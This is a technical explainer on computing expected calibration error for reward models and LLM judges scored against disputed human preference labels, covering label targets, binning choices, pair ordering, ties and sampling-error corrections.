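# Calibration error measured against noisy human preference labels, and the limits that disagreement sets

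## What can a predicted preference be calibrated to?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. Developers of language models apply the same test to forecasts of human preference. A model gives, say, a 70% chance that people will prefer response A to response B, and the developers compare many such forecasts with choices that people made. The comparison with rain is limited because people often disagree about which response is better, so whoever scores the forecast has to decide whose judgement counts as the outcome.

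### Where the probabilities come from

Human preference datasets consist of *preference pairs*. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, and an annotator (a person who labels data) picks the better response. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, put the size of such datasets at roughly 10,000 to 300,000 examples. They are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model learns to produce responses that people favour. People cannot judge every response during RLHF, so developers first build a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score.

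A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and that analysts have long used to rank sports teams from match results, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If they are 2.35 and 1.50, the difference is 0.85, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and 1/1.43 gives 0.70. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.35 and 101.50 also give 0.70. Equal scores give 0.50, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

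During training, the reward model's penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the response the annotator chose. When the model gives A a probability of 0.70, the penalty is 0.36 if the annotator chose A and 1.20 if the annotator chose B.

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that developers use to compare or grade responses in place of a human. Developers can get a preference probability from it without the Bradley-Terry formula, using the probability it assigns to each possible verdict, a percentage it writes in its output, or the share of repeated runs in which it picks A.

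### The definition, and the gap in it

Write f for the model's probability that A is preferred, and Y for the outcome: 1 if the reference judgement favours A, 0 if it favours B. A model is calibrated if

E[Y | f] = f

A model is calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it gives the same probability that A wins, the share A actually wins equals that probability. For example, A should win about 700 of 1,000 pairs given a probability of 0.70. This condition applies to groups of pairs rather than single pairs, so it would still hold if everybody preferred A on 700 of those pairs and B on the other 300. The usual measure of miscalibration, *expected calibration error* (ECE), groups the predictions and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the share A won across the groups.

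The definition does not specify what Y records. If 70 of 100 annotators chose A over the other response in a pair, "the probability that A is better" could mean three different things.

A predicted preference for A can mean the probability that A is the *latent correct label*, a right answer that exists whether or not the annotators found it. The vote count alone does not determine this probability. If each annotator errs independently and is right 70% of the time, a 70–30 vote makes A correct with near certainty, since the odds are (0.7/0.3)^40. But if the 70 who chose A all made the same mistake, such as assuming the longer answer was better informed, A may be wrong.

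It can also mean the chance that a randomly drawn annotator picks A. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) write π(x) for the *annotator distribution*, the probabilities with which annotators give item x each possible label. Researchers can't observe π(x) directly, so they estimate it from the vote shares, which in the example are 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B.

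A predicted preference can also be calibrated to the probability that the majority label is A. The *majority label* is the label most annotators of an item chose, treated as the single right answer. If 70% of the population prefers A, a panel of 100 people from that population would almost certainly favour A, so this probability is close to 1. It falls to 84% for a panel of five and 78% for a panel of three.

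Suppose a model predicts a 0.70 probability that annotators prefer response A on each of 1,000 pairs, and annotators split 70–30 in favor of A on every pair. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, A wins about 700 times and the model is calibrated. If the majority of a large panel decides each label, A wins all 1,000 and the same predictions are 30 percentage points too low. If the target is the latent correct label, the calibration error is undetermined because the example doesn't specify which responses are correct.

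### Which target each practice implies

People who train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula are normally trying to match the annotator distribution. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the assumptions under which this works. Each response has a fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The share of annotators who choose response A is then exactly the Bradley-Terry probability.

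Under that derivation's assumptions, A certainly has the higher utility, and the 0.70 describes only the spread among annotators. The number also depends on the assumed shape of their disagreement, so a normal curve in place of the logistic one would give a somewhat different probability for the same two scores. Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows from other assumptions, which place the randomness in the comparison itself, so the formula alone doesn't determine how to interpret the probability.

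A dataset with one label per pair also fits the annotator distribution, since each label is a single draw from π. Problems arise when training and testing use different targets. *MultiPref* is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning from preference strength, trains on one randomly chosen *MultiPref* label per comparison, to imitate usual RLHF practice, and evaluates on the majority label. This does little harm to accuracy, because 0.70 and 1 both put A ahead, but a calibration score on those test labels would penalize the 0.70.

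Researchers also commonly use the majority label to check an LLM judge. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compares its judge with the majority vote of three annotators on 400 pairs and reports that the two match 81.3% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge of how persuasive arguments are matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, which the paper compares with the 56.0% at which two humans matched each other. Because the 56.0% measures agreement with another individual rather than with the majority, a fairer comparison is 65.2%, the average share of annotators on the majority side. That figure is still slightly generous to the humans, since each annotator's own vote helped to make the majority.

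Other practices assume a latent correct label. To test how well reward models withstand bad data, Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs and counted each swap as an error. Counting swaps this way makes sense only if the original order was right.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgements per pair and averaged the three that agreed most into one score. They excluded pairs on which even those three differed widely, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. The filter does not distinguish between these two cases. A high score on the remaining pairs does not show how well a model would do on the disputed ones.

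A few researchers explicitly aim to match the annotator distribution. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define p* as the fraction of annotators who prefer one response to the other, and train a weighted collection of reward models to reproduce it. If 70% of annotators prefer A, models holding 70% of the total weight should score A higher. They measure the squared gap between the prediction and p* on each pair, which is stricter than requiring E[Y | f] = f because errors on different pairs cannot cancel. Baan and colleagues also ask that predictions match the annotator distribution on each item.

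### Mistakes or differences of opinion

The choice of target depends largely on why one thinks the 30 dissenters disagreed. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish two views of disagreement. In the first, it is *noise*, unwanted variation that hides the true label and comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or slips in running the task. In the second, it is *signal*, because annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience and can reasonably reach different answers. They place tasks on a scale between the two. Disagreement over how often the name Susan occurs in a document means somebody has miscounted, whereas people may disagree over whether a sentence is sexist without anyone having made a mistake.

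The noise view is supported by good evidence that people often disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better.

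Differences between people cannot explain any of this. But the 68.0% comes from only 75 repeats by ten people, so it could easily be ten points off. A changed verdict on two nearly equal responses is perhaps better described as indifference than as a mistake.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) supports the signal view. It gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people prefer a reply that affirms their faith, others prefer a secular one, and neither group has misread anything. In the paper's survey of 15,000 people in five countries, such preferences varied widely within every country.

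The survey does not show how much of the disagreement in ordinary datasets is of this kind, because the researchers wrote or selected the responses to differ in values. When they instead sampled four responses from ordinary language models, most sets contained no traditional reply, so annotators of ordinary pairs may seldom have to choose between faith and secular comfort. The researchers therefore collected more varied responses, and the resulting dataset includes over 2,500 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

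It also matters which people π describes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers on the 2,885 items where both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. This could reflect a difference between the populations, but chance could also produce it. If all four annotators came from one population that splits 70–30, two such unanimous pairs would contradict each other about 26% of the time.

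There is better, though still modest, evidence that the choice of annotator group matters. Three LLM judges all agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on the items where a judge kept its verdict when the responses were swapped. Over all items the gap was only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges its confidence interval reached zero. Even so, "a random annotator" has no definite meaning unless the group is specified.

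Both kinds of disagreement probably occur in most preference datasets, and Kraus and Kroll expect some noise even in the most subjective tasks. A 70–30 split looks the same whether the 30 were careless or had different tastes, so the votes cannot separate the two kinds. This is a problem for every target. The majority label discards the minority votes even when those voters had good reasons. A model that matches π exactly has also learned to predict careless votes.

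### How often people agree

The *pairwise agreement rate* is the probability that two randomly drawn annotators give the same item the same label. For the example pair it is 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58, well below the 70% who chose A. Agreement rates limit how well any model can score.

The agreement figures researchers quote most often are old. Shen and colleagues cite 76% for summarisation and 73% for following instructions, from projects in 2020 and 2022. Among newer sources, *TaP* (2025) describes a method for generating preference data and checks it with human annotators. *GDPval* (2025), from OpenAI, tests models on professional work by having experts compare a model's product with a human's.

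| Source | What people compared | Whose judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, citing work of 2020 | Summaries | Humans against the collected labels | 76% |
| Shen and colleagues, citing work of 2022 | Responses to instructions | Different annotators | 73% |
| *TaP* | 300 sampled pairs | Different annotators | nearly 80% |
| *GDPval* | Professional work products | Different experts; a tie against a win counts as half | 70.8% |
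| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness of arguments | Different annotators | 56.0% |
| Jha | MultiPref responses | Two experts; a tie is a label of its own | 49.9% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Answers to one's own queries | The same person, three days apart | 68.0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Two people choosing at random between two labels agree half the time, so 56.0% is close to chance. With three equally likely labels, chance agreement is a third, so the 49.9% for MultiPref is better than it looks. Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement for HelpSteer3-Preference, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where kappa corrects for chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they computed it after removing the outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs, and they name that filtering as one reason for the high value.

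These numbers are not evidence that people agree more today than they did in 2020, and agreement may fall in the future. The expert graders in *GDPval* agreed most about the weaker models' work, which was easier to tell apart from the human work and lost to it more often. If that pattern holds elsewhere, annotators will face closer comparisons and split their votes more often as models improve.

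## How is expected calibration error computed on preference pairs?

Once a developer has decided whose judgement counts as the outcome, they can compute expected calibration error with little more than sorting and averaging. The most likely mistake comes from the order in which preference datasets store the two responses.

### Bins, gaps and weights

Calibration is defined for groups of pairs that share the same probability. But reward-model scores are continuous, so two pairs almost never get the same probability. Developers therefore sort pairs with similar probabilities into *bins*, such as 0.70 to 0.80, and treat each bin as a group.

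With n pairs in total and n_b of them in bin b, the formula is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |ȳ_b − f̄_b|

Here f̄_b is the model's average predicted probability for the pairs in the bin, and ȳ_b is the *observed frequency*, the share of those pairs in which the predicted event happened. The difference between them is the bin's gap. The vertical bars remove its sign, so overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another. The formula weights each gap by the bin's share of the pairs, n_b / n, and Σ_b sums the results.

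Suppose a reward model compares 1,000 pairs. For each pair, take the response it favours, the probability it gives that response (its *confidence*), and whether the annotator chose the same response. The pairs fall into three bins:

| Average confidence | Pairs | Annotator agreed | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 400 | 52% | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.0120 |
| 0.75 | 350 | 66% | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.0315 |
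| 0.95 | 250 | 78% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.0425 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.086, so on average the model's confidence differs from the annotators' agreement by 8.6 percentage points. The smallest bin contributes about half of that.

In this example the model is overconfident in every bin, so the ECE of 0.086 equals the difference between its average confidence (72.0%) and the overall agreement (63.4%). The two numbers would differ if the model were overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. If agreement in the lowest bin were 58% instead of 52%, the ECE would still be 0.086, but the overall difference would shrink to 0.062.

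Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes 82 calibration measures, several of which are small changes to this formula. Without the absolute value, the formula gives the expected signed calibration error, which shows the direction of the miscalibration but lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Taking the largest gap instead of the average gives the maximum calibration error, which is 0.17 in the example. Lane also notes that some authors prefer "estimated" to "expected" calibration error, because it is computed from a finite sample and isn't a true expectation.

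### The reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots each bin's stated probability on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The three points in the example, (0.55, 0.52), (0.75, 0.66) and (0.95, 0.78), lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the gap grows as confidence rises.

Lane recommends plotting each point at the bin's average probability, because the midpoint can mislead when the predictions bunch at one end of the bin. Suppose the predictions between 0.90 and 1.00 average 0.98 and annotators agree with 95% of them. A point at the midpoint, 0.95, would fall exactly on the diagonal and hide the 0.03 gap between the average prediction and the agreement rate.

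The ECE equals the area between the plotted curve and the diagonal only if the predictions are spread evenly along the axis. A large gap where there are few pairs takes up a lot of the diagram but adds little to the score, so it helps to show the number of pairs in each bin next to the plot.

### When the chosen response always comes first

Many preference datasets store each pair as a chosen response followed by a rejected one. If the chosen response is always labeled A and f is the model's probability for it, P(chosen), then A wins every pair. The observed frequency is 1 in every bin, every gap is 1 − f̄_b, and the weighted sum is the average of 1 − P(chosen), wherever the bins fall. The sum is zero only if the model gives the chosen response a probability of 1 on every pair.

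This number is the mean absolute error, not a measure of calibration. A model that gives 0.70 to one response in each of 1,000 pairs is perfectly calibrated if annotators choose that response 700 times. Yet P(chosen) is 0.70 on 700 pairs and 0.30 on the other 300, an average of 0.58, so the miscoded ECE is 0.42. If the model made the same picks with complete certainty, P(chosen) would be 1 on 700 pairs and 0 on 300, and the miscoded ECE would improve to 0.30 even though the model had become overconfident. Lane lists mean absolute error as a separate measure, along with another author's advice not to report it.

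Shen and colleagues describe a slightly different version of the mistake, in which P(chosen) is the confidence and the outcome is whether the model picked correctly. The pick is correct exactly when P(chosen) is above 0.5, so agreement is 100% above 0.5 and 0% below it, and the score reaches zero only if every probability is 0 or 1. If no bin extends across 0.5, the human labels don't affect the score, so a model that was certain and wrong about every pair would also score zero.

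The correct ECE for the model in the three-bin example is 0.086. Coding every outcome as 1 gives 0.408, and the version Shen and colleagues describe gives 0.280.

Some datasets outside language models also store preferences this way. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, learn reward functions for robot control from comparisons of two recorded movements, mostly with computer-generated labels. Their dataset always puts the preferred movement second and labels it 1, which they say is why their reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range. They probably avoided the mistake of plotting the raw probability of the preferred movement, because that would also have produced points below 0.5 wherever the model was wrong, but a reader has to infer this from the shape of the diagram.

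### Two ways to fix the ordering

One remedy is to use the larger of the two probabilities as the confidence and count how often annotators chose that response. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (Pikus, LeVine and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. It treats the two responses as the classes of an ordinary classifier and turns their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two scores is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. The three-bin example also uses the larger probability as the confidence. This confidence is never below 0.5, so the reliability diagram covers only the range from 0.5 to 1.

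Shen and colleagues propose entering every pair twice, once in each order. One row lists the chosen response first and has outcome 1, and the other lists the rejected response first and has outcome 0. The forecast f is now the probability that the response listed first wins.

In the example, the 1,000 pairs become 2,000 rows. The 400 pairs at confidence 0.55 become 400 rows at 0.55, where the first response wins 52% of the time, and 400 rows at 0.45, where it wins 48%. The gap between confidence and win rate is 0.03 in both bins. Each of the other bins also gains a mirror image, and the two bins each have half the original weight, so the total is again 0.086.

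Shen and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent for the overall ECE and prefer theirs because it gives probabilities across the whole range from 0 to 1. For a reward model, the wider range mostly affects presentation, because the left half of the diagram repeats the right half upside down. The 2,000 rows contain only 1,000 human judgements, so error bars calculated as if there were 2,000 will be too narrow.

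The two methods agree only if the bins are symmetric around 0.5 and no bin crosses it. Ten equal-width bins meet this condition. With five, the middle bin runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and contains both copies of every close pair. Its average probability and observed frequency are then both exactly 0.5, whatever the annotators chose, so the bin adds nothing to the error. In the example, entering both orders would give 0.074 instead of 0.086. Fifteen bins, another common choice, have the same problem over a narrower range, from about 0.47 to 0.53.

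### Judges that favour a position

The two methods also assume that the model's probabilities for A and B add up to 1 whichever response comes first. This always holds for a reward model, because it scores each response separately. But an LLM judge usually reads both responses in one prompt, and many judges have a *position bias*, a tendency to favour the response in a particular position.

A judge with extreme position bias might give 0.80 to the first response every time. If a developer always shows it the chosen response first, the larger-probability method gives 0.80 confidence and 100% agreement, so the judge looks 20 points underconfident. If she runs it on both orders, it gives 0.80 to the first response in all 2,000 runs, but only half of those responses are the chosen ones, so the judge is 30 points overconfident. She can't skip the second run and fill in the reversed row as 1 −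 0.80, because that assumes the judge has no position bias and produces the same misleading 20-point gap.

Another option is to run both orders and average the results, as Kargi and Salinas (2026) do in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* with LLM judges that grade pairs of chatbot answers. For the extreme judge above, the average is 0.50 for each response, which is uninformative but no longer overconfident. The resulting ECE describes the two-run procedure, so a developer who plans to run the judge once per pair should test single runs, with the order chosen at random. The difference can matter a great deal, since one of Kargi and Salinas's judges changed its winner on 46.8% of French-language comparisons when they swapped the order.

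### Turning scores into probabilities

Many judges produce marks instead of probabilities. Kargi and Salinas ask each judge to mark both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. They average the six differences, and then average over the two orders, to get one score gap s. The confidence in the response with the higher marks is

1 / (1 + exp(−β|s|))

where β is a number they fit to human choices. (This is temperature scaling, with β as one over the temperature.) If the average marks are 7.5 and 6.0, the gap is 1.5. With β = 0.50, the value they found for one judge, the confidence is 0.68. Without the fitted number, that is with β = 1, it would be 0.82.

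Taking the absolute value of s makes each probability refer to the response the judge picked, so this is the larger-probability method again. The outcome is whether the human voter picked the same response. Kargi and Salinas then sort the comparisons into ten bins of equal count and apply the usual formula.

*WildReward* (2026), a reward model trained on people's everyday conversations with chatbots, uses a similar conversion called Platt scaling. Its formula multiplies the score margin between the chosen and rejected responses by one fitted number, a, and adds another, b. *WildReward* fits the two numbers on half of the test data and computes the ECE on the other half. A fit checked on its own data usually looks better than it is.

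The extra number b makes the ordering problem worse. If every outcome were 1, the fit could raise b until the confidence was almost 1 on every pair, and the ECE would be close to zero for any model. To prevent this, the outcome must record whether the model's own pick was right, or each pair must appear in both orders. If pairs appear in both orders, b should be zero, because two responses with equal scores can't both have a better than even chance of winning.

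In both of these cases, the ECE describes the scores after fitting. It doesn't show whether the original model's probabilities were any good.

### What to do with ties

Annotators are often allowed to call the two responses equally good. About 40% of the human votes in Kargi and Salinas's main dataset are ties. Kargi and Salinas exclude these from the calibration test because a tie favours neither response and so can't confirm or contradict the judge's pick. They also exclude comparisons where the judge picks no winner. Shen and colleagues likewise removed the ties from one of their datasets, which consists of public votes on chatbot answers.

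The way ties are counted can change the result considerably. Suppose a judge has a confidence of 0.70 on each of 1,000 comparisons, and voters choose its pick 420 times, the other response 180 times, and a tie 400 times. If ties are excluded, agreement is 420 out of 600, or 70%, and the calibration error is 0. If each tie counts as half a win, agreement is 62% and the error is 0.08. If each tie counts as a disagreement with the judge, agreement is 42% and the error is 0.28.

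Dropping ties tests the judge's estimate of the probability that a voter picks this response, given that she picks one. This suits a reward model trained only on pairs with a winner, but the result doesn't apply to the 40% of comparisons where voters saw no difference. Counting a tie as half a win treats those voters as if they had chosen by tossing a coin. The 42% is the right comparison if 0.70 is meant to be the chance that a voter actively chooses the response.

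Ties also affect the fitted probabilities. When Kargi and Salinas included human ties as half-wins in the fit, β fell to about 56% of its earlier value. At a score gap of 1.5, that would lower the judge's confidence from 0.68 to about 0.60. The meaning of "calibrated" therefore depends on how ties are treated.

### Binary, top-class and classwise versions

Papers use the name ECE for several calculations. *Binary* ECE compares the predicted probability of one fixed event, such as "A wins", with how often that event happens. *Top-class* ECE makes the same comparison for whichever outcome has the highest predicted probability. With two responses, this is the larger-probability method. *Classwise* ECE averages the binary ECEs of all possible outcomes, sometimes with weights.

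With only two outcomes, binary and classwise ECE are normally identical, because B's probabilities mirror A's. Top-class ECE can be lower than both when A and B stand for different kinds of response. Suppose A is always a new model's response and B an old model's. A judge gives A a probability of 0.70 on 500 pairs, and A wins 80% of them. It gives B a probability of 0.70 on another 500, and B wins 60%. The judge's picks win 70% of the time overall, so the top-class ECE is zero. But A wins 80% of the pairs where its probability is 0.70 and 40% of those where it is 0.30, so the judge underrates the new model by 0.10 in both groups, and the binary ECE is 0.10. Entering each pair in both orders also hides this error, because it mixes the two groups. If the dataset records which model wrote each response, binary ECE is worth computing too.

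The difference between top-class and classwise ECE matters more when a judge also predicts ties. Suppose it gives A 0.50, a tie 0.30 and B 0.20 on every comparison, while voters choose A 50% of the time, a tie 10% and B 40%. Top-class ECE is zero, because A wins as often as predicted. Classwise ECE is 0.13, the average of the gaps of 0, 0.20 and 0.20. An even stricter standard requires all three probabilities to be right at once, but Lane considers a binned version impractical because most of the bins would contain few comparisons or none.

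## How much of the score comes from the bins and the sample size?

Two equally well calibrated models can get quite different ECEs if their developers use different bins or different numbers of pairs. Wide bins hide real miscalibration, which makes the score too low. Bins with few pairs pick up chance variation in the labels, which makes the score too high. Narrowing the bins reduces the first error and increases the second.

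### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a bin contains 200 pairs. On 100 of them, the model gives its favoured response a probability of 0.60, and that response wins 80 times. On the other 100, it gives a probability of 0.80, and the favoured response wins 60 times. The average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.70, so the bin's gap is zero, even though the predictions in each group differ from that group's win rate by 0.20. The absolute value in the ECE formula doesn't prevent this, because the formula averages over the bin before taking it.

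In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) constructed a more extreme case. A classifier makes 450 predictions with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all right. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 predictions fall between 0.5 and 0.6. Their average confidence is 0.553 and their accuracy is 0.550, so the ECE is 0.003. With twenty bins, the boundary at 0.55 would separate the two groups and the ECE would be 0.465.

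The score of 0.465 may not be the better description of this classifier. Changing every prediction to 0.55 would make it perfectly calibrated without moving any prediction by more than 0.03. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) mention an alternative measure from earlier work, the distance to the closest calibrated predictor. On that measure the classifier's error is at most 0.03. But a developer couldn't use either of the small numbers to find out how often the predictions at 0.58 are right.

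Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it, whichever bins are used. They also show that for any fixed set of bins there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

The effect also appears with real models. Kumar and colleagues measured the calibration error of a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 examples from ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. It was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. Some of this rise could be chance variation, since narrower bins hold fewer examples.

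When a model gives only a few distinct probabilities, each can have its own bin, so errors at different predictions don't cancel. An LLM judge that only writes 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, for example, needs four bins. Reward models give continuous probabilities, so their true error can always be larger than the binned error.

### Errors that come from having few pairs

Now take a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a bin holds n_bin pairs, and the model's favoured response has a probability p of winning each one. The share it actually wins will vary around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n_bin). For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore

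0.80 × √(p(1−p)/n_bin)

A perfectly calibrated model has a true gap of zero in every bin, but ECE takes the absolute value of each measured gap, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If 15 bins share 1,000 pairs equally, each holds about 67. With p at 0.7 in every bin, the expected absolute gap per bin is 0.045, so the model's expected ECE is also 0.045.

The table gives the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model for other combinations, again with p at 0.7 and equally full bins.

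| Pairs | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.026 |

The sampling error grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. More pairs reduce only this error, so any bias from wrong labels remains.

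Disputed pairs make the problem worse, because p(1−p) is largest when p is 0.5. With 1,000 pairs and 15 bins, a perfect model has an expected ECE of 0.045 on pairs that split annotators 70–30, but 0.021 on pairs where 95% of them agree. A reader who saw only the two scores might conclude that the model was worse calibrated on the disputed pairs.

The inflation is smaller when the model is miscalibrated. In the same setting with p near 0.7, a true gap of 0.05 in every bin gives an expected ECE of 0.061, and a true gap of 0.10 gives 0.102. Eliminating a true gap of 0.05 would therefore lower the expected ECE only from 0.061 to 0.045, so ECE is least able to distinguish between models that are already well calibrated.

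Developers can find the chance level for their own data by simulation. They draw an artificial winner for each pair using the model's probability, then compute the ECE of these outcomes. Repeating this 1,000 times shows the range of scores a perfectly calibrated model would get. With 1,000 pairs, 15 bins and p at 0.7, about 5% of the simulated scores would exceed 0.06, so a measured ECE of 0.05 is no evidence of miscalibration. Lane describes a more general version called consistency resampling, which also resamples the predictions.

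The chance level would be much lower for the reward model with an ECE of 0.086 on 1,000 pairs in three bins. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.017, so most of the 0.086 comes from miscalibration rather than chance.

A test against the chance level has the opposite weakness in very large datasets. As Lane points out, real models never match the ideal exactly, so with enough data the test will always find a difference from zero. The size of the error is then more useful to report.

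### Equal widths or equal counts

*Equal-width* bins each cover the same range of probabilities, such as 0.70 to 0.80. *Equal-mass* bins each hold the same number of pairs. Kargi and Salinas used ten equal-mass bins for their LLM judges. Researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins but have no agreed rule for how many to use or where to place them, according to Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*.

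The same number of bins can divide preference data more or less finely, depending on how the bins are drawn. With the larger-probability method, at most eight of 15 equal-width bins between 0 and 1 contain any pairs, while all 15 equal-mass bins do. The equal-mass bins therefore divide the data about twice as finely, which raises the chance level by roughly 40% if the eight equal-width bins hold about the same number of pairs each.

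The best evidence for equal-mass bins comes from simulations by Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real model, so they simulated data for which they could calculate it. Using the outputs of ten image classifiers, they fitted one curve to the distribution of confidences and another to the relation between confidence and accuracy. They treated these curves as the truth and calculated the true error from them. They then drew 1,000 artificial datasets at each sample size and compared the average estimate with the true error.

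Equal-mass bins gave a smaller bias than equal-width bins for all three binned estimators tested. Most of the classifiers' confidences were close to 1, so equal-width bins put nearly everything in the top bin and left the others almost empty. The advantage of equal-mass bins was smaller on ImageNet, where the confidences were less concentrated. Reward models often give probabilities well below 1 on disputed pairs, so equal-mass bins may help only modestly there too.

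Equal-mass bins also seem to make rankings of methods less sensitive to the number of bins. Nixon and colleagues ranked several methods of adjusting a classifier's probabilities, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width ones. However, when they ranked ten models with many calibration measures, the rankings from equal-width measures were slightly more consistent with each other than those from equal-mass measures.

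But an equal-mass bin can become very wide where predictions are sparse, which brings back the cancellation problem. Equal-mass bins also work poorly for LLM judges that give round percentages. If a judge gives 80% to 400 of 1,000 pairs, each of ten bins holds only 100 pairs, so the identical predictions are split across several bins and the score depends on how the software breaks ties.

### Subtracting the sampling error

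Since the size of the sampling error is predictable, it is possible to subtract an estimate of it. Kumar and colleagues studied a correction from meteorology that does this for the squared calibration error, which averages the squares of the gaps instead of their absolute values. Using the notation for ECE, with f̄_b as the average prediction in bin b and ȳ_b as the observed frequency, the corrected estimate is

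Σ_b (n_b / n) × [(f̄_b − ȳ_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b) / (n_b − 1)]

The second term in the brackets estimates how much chance alone adds to the squared gap. Suppose a bin holds 100 pairs with an average confidence of 0.70, and annotators agree with the model on 76. The gap is 0.06, and its square is 0.0036. Subtracting the second term, which is 0.0018, leaves 0.0018. The square root of that gives a corrected gap of 0.042.

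If annotators agreed on 73 pairs instead, the correction would exceed the squared gap and the bin's contribution would be negative. Negative values offset bins where chance made the gap too large, so setting them to zero would bring back part of the bias.

This cancellation across bins saves a lot of data. To estimate the squared error to within half of its true value, the uncorrected method needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bins B, while the corrected method needs a number proportional to √B. The corrected method still estimates the binned error rather than the true error, because it doesn't recover errors that cancelled inside a bin.

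Kumar and colleagues have no exact formula for the bias of ordinary ECE, so they offer a heuristic. They add fresh random variation to each bin's observed frequency, measure the average rise in ECE, and subtract it from the original score. On two image benchmarks, with 15 or 100 bins, the corrected score was much closer than ordinary ECE to the value on the full test set.

For a perfectly calibrated model, the heuristic removes only about 41% of the bias. The measured gaps already contain chance variation, and adding an equal amount again raises their average by a factor of only √2, so subtracting the increase leaves most of the bias in place. With 1,000 pairs, 15 bins and p at 0.7, the expected score would fall from 0.045 to about 0.026, while the correct value is zero.

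### Letting the data choose the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues propose a *monotonic sweep*. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. At the first fall, it goes back to the previous number of bins. The method assumes that a sensible model should be right at least as often when it is more confident, so a fall probably means that the bins hold too few examples.

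In the simulations, the sweep had an average absolute bias of 0.35, against 0.50 for the corrected estimator with equal-mass bins, presumably in percentage points. Roelofs and colleagues also used calibration scores to choose the best of three methods for adjusting the probabilities of each of the ten classifiers. Choosing by the sweep's score gave the method with the lowest true error, as estimated from fitted curves, for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for standard ECE.

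For perfectly calibrated models, the corrected estimator was better than the sweep. In the simulations, the ideal number of bins for these models was four or fewer, but the sweep tended to use more.

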